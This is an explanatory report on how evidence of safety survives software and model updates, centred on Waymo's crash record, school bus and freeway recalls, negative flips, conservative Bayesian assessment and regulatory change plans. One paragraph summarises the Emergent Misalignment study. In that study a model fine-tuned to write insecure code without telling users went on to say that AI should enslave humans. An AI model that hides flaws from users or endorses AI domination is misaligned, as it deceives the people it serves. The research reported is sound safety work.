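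Other limits matter more for judging whether the current software is safe. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because each release alone would have too few. Recent miles dominate the total as the fleet grows, but a fault in the newest release could still take a long time to show. The human benchmark also includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so it is a fair measure of the driving that the cars replace, but not of what a careful driver could achieve. The record also includes help from remote staff, so it describes the whole service rather than the model alone.

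The totals are most informative about common kinds of crash in the places where Waymo already operates. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the roughly 404 that human drivers would have had, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169.

The totals are much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. Its 271.3 million miles almost match the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's example, but that example applies only to a single unchanged system with no deaths.

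The data also leave out several other hazards. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and the cities covered get no appreciable snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. An event that affects a whole fleet at once, such as an earthquake or a cyberattack, may never have happened during the period. Illegally passing a school bus or entering a closed lane appears in the totals only if the car hits something.

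Even a hazard that does cause crashes can get much worse without noticeably changing the total. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes. If one rare situation accounted for 1% of them and an update made it ten times as dangerous, the total over the same distance would rise to about 200. That increase could be due to chance, and Waymo could still report about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

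For each software release, Waymo bases its claim that its cars are safe enough on a safety case and a set of acceptance criteria that it applies before the release goes on the road. It does not present these comparisons as proof of that claim.

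## How much old evidence survives an update?

Waymo's crash record combines miles driven by many software releases. How much the miles from an earlier release count as evidence about the current one depends on what changed in between. Engineers face the same question whenever they replace part of a tested system, and they have methods for limiting retesting. These methods work less well for a trained model because developers can rarely confine the effects of retraining to the behaviour they want to fix.

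### Why a fix can change other behaviour

A programmer can often fix one behavior in ordinary software without changing others. If a self-driving car fails to stop for an ambulance with its lights on, the programmer can add a rule for that situation and check that the new lines run only when it occurs. In a trained model, the same parameters help produce many different answers, so changing them to correct one answer can alter others.

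A model with two parameters is enough to show this. Suppose a car stops when the following score reaches 1:

score = w₁ × flashing lights + w₂ × vehicle size

The weights start at w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.3. An ambulance at the roadside has the values 1 and 1, so it scores 0.9 and the car wrongly drives on. Training raises each weight in proportion to the value it multiplies, which here means adding 0.1 to both. The ambulance now scores 1.1 and the car stops. But a parked lorry with faint hazard lights has the values 0.5 and 2, so its score rises from 0.9 to 1.15. The car used to drive past it correctly but now stops behind it.

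In this model, training on a case with values a₁ and a₂ changes the score of a case with values b₁ and b₂ by

step × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)

The other case keeps its old score only if the sum is zero. Roughly the same formula holds for small steps in a neural network, where the values are the slopes of the output with respect to each parameter. The sum can then have billions of terms, so it is rarely exactly zero. Most of the resulting changes are tiny, and these matter only where the model was already close to giving a different answer.

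Ordinary training does little to prevent this because the average error can fall even when the error on a particular case rises, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 10,000 cases from 95% to 96%:

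| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 |

The update fixed 300 errors and introduced 200 new ones, but the accuracy figures reflect only the net reduction of 100 errors. They would be the same if the update had fixed 100 errors and introduced none, or fixed 500 and introduced 400. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the expected number of new errors would be 380.

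In an early measurement of the problem, *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of all images without improving overall accuracy. The paper calls these new errors negative flips. Even moving from AlexNet, a much weaker design, to a modern network caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

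The team then tried to reduce negative flips by adding a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ × (α + β × c) × distance between the two models' outputs

Here c is 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 otherwise, and the constants λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty. The penalty for departing from the old model is therefore larger on examples the old model got right. When the team trained a small network twice, the penalty cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. Simply giving more weight to examples the old model got right reduced flips only to 5.72% on ImageNet and raised them from 7.77% to 11.07% on a collection of wildlife photographs.

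Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are some of its results on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right before the update | Of those, wrong afterwards |
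|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MATH | +19.6 points | 2,510 | 152 (6.1%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MATH | +23.6 points | 1,139 | 228 (20.0%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 points | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 points | 880 | 217 (24.7%) |

These percentages are shares of the cases the old model got right, whereas Yan and colleagues report shares of all cases. The MMLU-Pro figure probably overstates the loss of ability, because the old Gemma model got only about 29% of the questions right and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. Guessing the answer to a MATH problem is much harder, so the flips there are better evidence of lost ability. The models were small by current standards, and each answered every question only once.

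Sheng and Lu also tested whether a developer could predict the flips from signals such as the new model's confidence or how far its output had moved. No single signal worked best for every task and update. In three cases, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. With the best signal for each update, this caught between 29% and 40% of the flips. It also lost some of the new model's improvements, and the signals that compare the two versions produced a clear net gain in only one case.

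A product built on another company's model can get worse when that model is updated, even if nothing else changes. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used language models to grade search results and changed the model while keeping the instructions fixed. With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6%. With another set, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. How well a set of instructions worked with the older model was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work with the newer one.

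### A narrow change with broad effects

Most of the updates in these studies were whole new releases, so the results may overstate the effect of a small repair. But a small amount of fine-tuning can also have wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

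Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in each example requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

Later work describes the misalignment as broad but uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in partly the same directions on training prompts and test questions. This fits the explanation that different behaviours share parameters.

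The result from Betley and colleagues shows that the subject of the training data is a poor guide to which behaviours need retesting. A developer who had retested only the model's coding would have missed the worst changes. Betley and colleagues chose harmful training data, so their result does not show that an ordinary safety fix will make a model malicious.

### Deciding what to test again

In ordinary engineering, change impact analysis limits how much engineers have to retest after a change. They list what changed, trace which components and requirements depend on it, and decide which earlier evidence still holds. If a car's model is retrained, earlier tests of the brakes and camera hardware may mostly still hold. Tests of a separate monitor that can stop the car may also hold, unless the new model places demands on the monitor that the old one did not. But engineers usually don't know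 which of the model's answers depend on which parameters, so they have to treat all of its behaviour as possibly affected.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, notes that changes are easier to audit if they stay outside the model's main parameters, for example in a small add-on module. Removing the module restores the old model exactly. While the module is active, it can still affect many answers, and the survey finds no agreed way to audit such a change afterwards.

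Developers can save some effort by running both versions on the same recorded inputs, because a negative flip can occur only where the two disagree. If they disagree on 3% of 1,000,000 recorded cases, people need to check 30,000 cases instead of a million to find every flip in that collection. This works well for a classifier, but it is harder for free text, where two different answers may both be right, and for driving, where a different action changes what happens next.

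Regression tests, which repeat cases that the old version passed, are good at catching common failures. If an update breaks 2% of such cases, 100 randomly chosen tests have an 87% chance of revealing at least one failure. If it breaks one in 10,000, even 1,000 tests have only about a 10% chance. Developers therefore need to include rare hazards deliberately and keep some of those cases out of training.

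A staged release limits the harm from regressions that the tests miss. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, an update causes one serious failure per 10,000 requests, and the developer takes two days to notice and withdraw it. A full release would cause about 200 failures, and a release to 1% of users about two. Rolling back also makes the old version's record relevant again, provided the conditions of use have not changed. However, rolling back cannot undo harm already done, and the developer will not do it in response to a failure that nobody has detected.

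*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage of a release to a cautious prediction of failure-free operation.

### Giving past operation partial credit

A developer can rerun old test cases on a new model but cannot repeat years of service. Under IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao argue in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (2021) that this rule discards useful information. A small change can make a system much less reliable but rarely does, so the old record is still somewhat relevant.

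To work out that degree, they use conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to say how likely every possible failure rate is. The conservative version requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and it gives the worst result produced by any set of probabilities that fits those beliefs.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to an old system and its replacement. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act) and 90% sure that the new system is no worse.

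1. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 1% + 10% = 11%. With a probability of at least 89%, then, the new system also fails at most once in 1,000 demands.
2. For the remaining 11%, the assessor has assumed nothing, so in the worst case the new system fails every time.
3. The expected probability of failure is therefore at most 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111.

Before any new tests, an excellent old record and a probable improvement thus guarantee only that the expected failure probability is at most about one in nine. A system that always fails cannot pass a single test, so even a few passed tests lower this bound sharply. The last column below gives the result for an assessor who ignores the old system and initially treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, which is not a conservative assumption.

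| Tests of the new system, all passed | Worst-case expected failure probability, using the old record | Expected failure probability, ignoring the old record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

The old record helps most when there are few new tests. The worst-case figure never drops below 0.001, because the assessor claimed nothing better about the old system. It could drop further if the assessor had some confidence that the old system has no faults at all. Such confidence may be reasonable for a simple emergency shutdown system, but hardly for a large neural network.

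Littlewood and colleagues show that even if a new system is certain to be no worse than the old one, it can be too optimistic to reuse the old system's probabilities and revise them with new tests. The update may have improved a bad system enough to pass the tests but not enough to make it safe. For example, suppose the old system's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.0001. If the new system has the same probabilities and passes 100 tests, the bad possibility is almost ruled out, and the expected failure probability is about 0.0001. Now suppose the update would improve a bad system from 0.1 to 0.01 and leave a good one unchanged. A system with a failure probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests, so the expected failure probability after a pass is about 0.0028, or 27 times as high.

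The method also makes assumptions that are harder to justify after retraining. It treats each demand as independent, with a constant probability of failure, and requires tests that represent real use. Most importantly, the assessor must justify the 90% confidence that the new system is no worse. Salako and colleagues would base this on how often similar fixes have made things worse. Even after 20 comparable updates, all harmless, a developer can be 95% sure only that fewer than about 14% of such updates do harm. Most developers would also struggle to show that all 20 were harmless.

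More failure-free experience with an old system can lower confidence in the new one. In examples by Salako and colleagues with a limit of one failure in 100 million runs, failure-free runs of the old system raised confidence in the new one up to about 500 million runs, after which further runs lowered it. This happens because an extremely long record suggests that the old system was almost perfect, while the assessor's beliefs still allow the new one to be much worse.

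*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. The software stays the same in this example, and the paper leaves updates to future work, so the figure does not apply directly to a retrained model.

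The old record must also distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad show that records that only count failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For example, a safety monitor can fail by braking when there is no hazard or by missing a real one, and a plain count does not separate the two.

### Changes that regulators accept in advance

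The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers settle in advance how they will justify some updates. Congress wrote this option into law in 2022, and the FDA reissued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in August 2025. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. The plan has three parts:

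- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It also states whether updates will be automatic and whether every site will get the same version. The changes must normally keep the device within its intended use.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the tests and pass marks before anyone has built the new version.
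- The impact assessment compares the modified device with the original, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

The plan therefore carries over the FDA's agreement on which new evidence will be enough, not the old test results. The plan's value depends on the pass marks, because a protocol that required only higher overall accuracy would accept the update from 95% to 96% even if the 200 new errors were all missed cancers.

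The law also limits gradual decline. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, which Littlewood and colleagues give as an example of a "no worse" argument. A manufacturer using this route may compare a new device only with the version the FDA originally authorised, not with one later changed under a plan. Otherwise small losses could add up. If each of ten successive versions made 5% more errors than the one before, the last would make 63% more than the original.

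The EU's AI Act takes a related approach, requiring a new conformity assessment when a system it classes as high-risk undergoes a "substantial modification". The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

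Both regimes favour changes planned in advance, but the FDA always reviews the plan, whereas the AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The EU criterion is also hard to apply to unplanned retraining, because the provider can't know whether a change affects compliance without testing the new model, including for behaviour that the retraining was not supposed to change.

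### The cost of waiting

Repeating every test after every update would be safer only if delay did no harm. Suppose a known fault injures two people a week and full revalidation of the fix takes ten weeks. Waiting would allow 20 injuries. Suppose also that the fix has a 10% chance of introducing a new fault that injures 50 people a week and goes unnoticed for four weeks. Releasing the fix at once would also lead to 20 injuries on average.

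A week of targeted regression tests that catches 80% of such new faults would do much better. There would be two injuries during the delay and an average of four from new faults the tests miss, plus some further harm from the old fault whenever the tests find a new one that the developer has to fix. A long delay would be justified if the new fault could kill thousands of people at once, because even a small chance of missing it would then outweigh the harm from waiting.

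Heavy revalidation can also discourage improvement. Yan and colleagues observe that companies update trained models only sporadically, even though better methods keep appearing, because any regression may break the systems that depend on those models. An authorised change plan reduces the revalidation burden for foreseeable updates, but urgent fixes are often unforeseen.

In an emergency, the developer can often restrict the system's use before changing the model, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. Because the model stays the same, its earlier record still applies to the remaining conditions, and the developer has time to test the fix properly. Restricting use is less attractive when the service prevents harm. A hospital that switches off a faulty sepsis alert also loses the correct warnings, so it may have to accept a fix with less evidence and have staff watch more closely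 for new errors.

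## What did Waymo's school bus fixes show?

In autumn 2025, after a software update, Waymo's driverless taxis began illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo released a fix within weeks and turned down a request to keep its cars off the road at school times. The illegal passes continued, and federal investigators are still trying to find out why.

### The August release and the November fix

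Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and move off to clear the path while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

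According to Waymo, this had not happened before the August release, although the feature for yielding to buses was older. To catch the problem, testers would have had to rerun encounters with stopped school buses after changing a different part of the software.

The first event Waymo knows of took place on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. A news report from Atlanta showed a car, possibly the same one, on that date. It stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a bus and past the students getting off. That report led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an evaluation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

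That month, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the fault and wrote a software change. On October 30, a company safety committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. After what Waymo called "successful validation", it installed the hotfix in stages between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritized keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, and it included other improvements to driving near buses. In its filing, Waymo did not describe any tests, give a pass mark, or say whether the fix involved retraining a model or changing ordinary code.

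Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. All of them already had the hotfix, so the recall added no new fix. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14 and reported no collisions.

### Incidents after the fix

The best public record comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In a November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office noted the district's 19 documented incidents and asked whether Waymo would comply with the request (Topka, 2025).

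Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). When it announced the recall on December 5, it said it believed the November updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). A week later, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials had pointed to at least three incidents after the hotfix was in every car. By late January, the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

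One possible reason is that the hotfix addressed only one of several faults. Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed. Those cases do not match the fault in the recall report, in which a car yields to the bus and then moves off too early. If Koopman is right, the hotfix could have passed every test of the fault it was written for and still left other causes untouched. The requirement that matters is broader, because Texas law requires drivers both to stop for a school bus showing its signals and to remain stopped.

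The district also tried to help Waymo collect data. In a statement quoted by Koopman, Waymo said the two had worked on "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and that it was reviewing the results. Koopman describes this as creating extra training data for a rare situation. The recordings might help a car recognise a bus's signals, but they would not obviously fix the fault in the recall report, where the car had already yielded. The later incidents do not show that the data failed to help, because Waymo had not said whether it had already trained on the recordings. Waymo could also use the recordings as a test, as long as it keeps those of some buses out of training.

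### A wrong answer from a remote human

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of one later incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The incident happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in clear weather and daylight.

1. A school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.
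2. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Nobody crashed.

The car's software had done much of what the law requires. It stopped, and it drove on only after the agent answered. A test of the software alone might count this encounter as a success, especially if the testers assumed that remote staff always answer correctly. But Waymo's service on public roads consists of the software, the staff, the video they see, the questions they receive and the rules for acting on their answers, and validation has to cover all of these together.

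An example with invented numbers shows how much errors by remote staff can matter. Suppose an update makes the cars more cautious around school buses, so they make fewer mistakes on their own but ask remote staff for help more often. The staff answer 2% of questions wrongly, and each wrong answer leads to an illegal pass.

| Per 10,000 encounters with a stopped school bus | Before the update | After the update |
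|---|---|---|
| Illegal passes without human help | 40 | 10 |
| Requests for help | 100 | 1,000 |
| Illegal passes after a wrong answer | 2 | 20 |
| All illegal passes | 42 | 30 |

The software's own errors fall by 75%, but illegal passes fall by only 29%. Further training could eventually reduce the number of requests, but it would not make the staff's answers more reliable. Waymo might have to improve the video, reword the question or train the agents differently to get better answers. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No". A thorough test would include deliberately wrong and late answers to check whether a car stays stopped when the stop arm is clearly still out.

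### Did the fix reduce the rate?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that schools in Atlanta had recorded six violations in addition to Austin's. According to the NHTSA filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents identified in the first evaluation took place after November 17, 2025. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential.

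It is tempting to conclude that the fix made no difference, or even made things worse. But the August release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Almost 51 weeks then passed before the query opened, or about 35 if school holidays took up the rest. If the cars met school buses equally often in both periods and the rate of illegal passes did not change at all, about 80% of the incidents would fall in the later one:

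35 / (9 + 35) ≈ 80%

If the cars met twice as many buses per week in the later period, the figure would be 89%. Waymo's mileage did grow, passing 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and reaching 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. That is an average of more than three million miles a week, compared with about two million a week in October 2025. A majority of 60%, for example, would therefore mean the rate had fallen considerably. NHTSA and Waymo were also looking harder for such incidents by then, which would raise the later count.

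The later incidents show that the hotfix did not solve the whole problem. Whether it fixed the specific fault it was meant to fix depends on what caused those incidents. If a car again moved off to get out of a bus's way, the original fault was still there. The January 12 incident seems to have had a different cause.

Austin's figures are easier to compare over time because the district had cameras throughout the period. It documented 19 incidents by late November, or between one and two per school week, depending on whether the count starts when the school year began or when the August release came into wide use. Over the next six or so school weeks, it documented four or five more. That suggests a lower rate, but with so few incidents, chance could explain much of the difference.

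Koopman quotes Waymo as claiming "material improvement in our performance since our software update". Austin's figures are consistent with that claim. However, Waymo gave no rate and no limit to compare it with, so the statement cannot show that the cars met the requirement. Koopman points out that material improvement is easier to achieve when a system starts out ten times worse than it needs to be.

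Waymo's most recent claim is more specific. In November 2026 it said it had received no citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Roughly 20 school weeks fell between April and early November. At Austin's winter pace, that district alone would have recorded about 15 incidents in that time, so if Waymo's claim is complete, chance is not a plausible explanation for the lack of citations. Something had probably improved by the spring.

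That improvement is not evidence that the November hotfix worked, because Waymo's cars were still passing school buses illegally in January. A later software release, better remote assistance or routes with fewer school buses could each explain it. Twenty weeks without a citation also doesn't show that violations have stopped. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15 citations a week, or about five in a school year. And many violations never lead to a citation, including the first event on Waymo's own list.

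NHTSA has not announced a result from the query, and opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. If it decides the fix was inadequate, it can press for a new or wider recall. The NTSB's investigation is also still open.

### Whether to keep driving near school buses

Koopman argues that Waymo should have stopped operating near school buses early on, until it could prove to school districts that it had solved the problem. This would have removed stopped school buses from the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are meant to operate safely. The cars could, for example, have avoided scheduled stops at the published times or treated every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off.

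By Koopman's standard, a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation, so good average results would not excuse a failure in a situation that such a driver handles easily. Waymo replied to the criticism with an average, saying that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. It also told the Austin district that it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

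Waymo's position is defensible if people would otherwise drive the same trips. Suppose its roughly 200 cars in Austin each cover 1,000 miles a week, with a fifth of those miles at school times. At the average rates Waymo publishes, having people drive those 40,000 miles a week instead would cause about one extra injury crash every eight weeks. At the winter rate, Waymo's cars would illegally pass about six school buses in those eight weeks, and none of the passes documented so far is known to have hurt anyone.

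But a car that hits a child beside a school bus is likely to do far more harm than a typical injury crash. IIHS found no reduction in crashes in its small Austin sample, so the benefit there is uncertain. The comparison also assumes that Waymo would stop driving entirely at school times. Avoiding known bus stops would give up much less of any benefit, and the district has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016.

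Koopman also calls the incidents a "collapse of Waymo's safety argument", because the company's validation had let through both the original fault and two failed fixes. Two seems too high, since the recall report names the November software as the remedy, which means Waymo announced the same fix twice. Still, Waymo's checks before release missed a failure to obey a very clear traffic rule, and its checks of the fix did not prevent more violations. These failures are a good reason to want more than Waymo's word that the next fix works. They do much less to undermine the company's record on common kinds of crash, which is based on crash counts rather than the quality of its internal tests.

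Some of Koopman's evidence that people do better is weaker than it looks. Waymo's 24 violations in Austin amount to 12 per 100 of its cars there, compared with about one per 100 human drivers. But a robotaxi may drive several times as far in a week as a private car, which would narrow the gap. The district also reported that about 98% of drivers who got a ticket in the autumn did not get a second, and Koopman concludes that people learn from tickets. However, if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a given term, about 99% of ticketed drivers would avoid another even if they learned nothing from the first.

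### Floods and freeways

In 2026, Waymo responded to two other failures by restricting where its cars could drive. On April 20, an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into the water. That same day, Waymo began using weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It recalled 3,791 vehicles while still working on a final remedy.

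A restriction like this helps only if the company can predict when and where the danger will arise. It would not protect a car from a flood in a place that neither the weather controls nor the maps identify as risky. School buses are harder to avoid than floods because they are on ordinary streets every school day, but their timetables make them much easier to predict.

The freeway case shows how hard it is to decide when to lift a restriction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the sequence:

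- In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.
- On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes.
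- From June 16, Waymo installed new software to recognise construction zones better and give them priority over other freeway hazards. It also gave remote staff more ability to help. Cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

Waymo's explanation in May resembled the one for the school buses. In both cases, the software could put a lesser goal, such as avoiding another hazard or keeping out of a bus's way, ahead of a more important one. The first repair in each case dealt with the failures that had just occurred, and others followed.

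Incidents also recurred after the June remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an imminent hazard, and Waymo took them off freeways nationwide. These 11 incidents led to the company's latest freeway recall.

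The first of them came at least 14 weeks after the cars had returned to freeways. Anyone judging the June software by its first three months might have concluded that it worked. Rivers reports that Waymo will keep its cars off freeways until it is confident about how they handle closed lanes. To justify that confidence, Waymo would need to test the cars on many kinds of closure, including some it didn't use to design the fix.

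## What do engineering standards ask for besides a better model?

A better model alone might not have prevented the illegal pass in Austin on January 12, because the car moved off after a remote worker's wrong answer. Engineering standards treat building the model as one step among several. They also require developers to analyse hazards, write requirements and test at several levels, and to have someone else check the work on the most dangerous systems.

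### One requirement through the V-model

Safety engineers often organise this work around the V-model, a V-shaped diagram of development. The left arm runs down from the needs and hazards of real use to increasingly detailed requirements and designs. Engineers build the parts at the bottom. The right arm runs back up through checks, each of which tests the built parts or system against what the team wrote at the same level on the left.

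For a driverless taxi that has to stop for school buses, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Written on the way down | Checked on the way up |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Children can get on and off without a taxi passing them | Validation of the whole service, including remote staff, on real school routes |
| Vehicle | The car stops for a bus with its signals on and stays stopped until they are off | Trials on a closed course and in simulation, including wrong answers from remote staff |
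| Parts | The detector recognises the signals from 80 metres, and the planner puts staying stopped ahead of clearing the way | Separate tests of the detector and the planner |
| Bottom of the V | Code and training | |

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, asking how the car could end up driving past a stopped bus. It might fail to detect the bus, misinterpret the signals, start moving too early or act on a wrong answer. The engineers judge how likely and severe each failure is, then write requirements to prevent it.

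The requirement for the vehicle determines what each part has to do. A car travelling at 40 mph that takes half a second to react and brakes gently (at 3 metres per second squared) needs about 62 metres to stop. The detector therefore has to recognise the signals from further away than that, and 80 metres leaves some margin.

Retraining the detector happens at the bottom of the V. It may help the detector pass its own test, but it can't correct the planner's priorities or add a missing rule for remote staff. After retraining, the team also has to reconsider every check further up the right arm that depends on the detector.

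Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York who helped develop AMLAS, a method for arguing that trained components are safe, has published a worked example for stop signs. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives the detector's requirements as follows:

1. A safety analysis sets the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
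2. The number of signs the car is likely to meet in that distance turns this into an acceptable chance of missing any one sign.
3. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the system's designers work out how many detections the car needs before it can respond safely.
4. The car's top speed and its worst braking performance determine how early it needs them.

The detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres on the car's path. It must report no sign in more than 99% of the frames that have none. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

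Even requirements this precise need validation. A detector can score 95% by finding 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and missing the other completely, perhaps because a branch partly covers it. It would meet the requirement as written, but the car would still drive through some junctions. If the misses were independent instead, the detector would miss five frames in a row only about once in three million times. The 99% figure allows one false detection every ten seconds at ten frames per second, so it makes sense only if another part of the car combines the frames properly.

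### Testing as a check on the process

In ordinary debugging, a team tests the product and fixes whatever fails until it finds no more failures. Koopman and Michael Wagner argued in 2016, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, that testing in safety engineering instead checks whether a disciplined development process worked.

Like Kalra and Paddock, they hold that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from how the developer specified, designed and reviewed the system, and testing then checks a sample of the result.

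This changes what a clean test result means. Suppose one team's careful process leaves two faults in its product, and another team's careless process leaves 200. Each team's tests find half of the faults. Both teams fix what they found, rerun the tests and pass everything, but the careful team's product still has one fault and the careless team's has 100. Only the first test run showed the difference, with one failure for the careful team and 100 for the careless team.

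When a test fails, a disciplined team therefore also asks how the fault got past the earlier steps and what else may have got past them the same way. After Waymo's August 2025 release, that would have meant asking why no test had shown how a change to the prediction software affected driving near school buses before the change reached the road.

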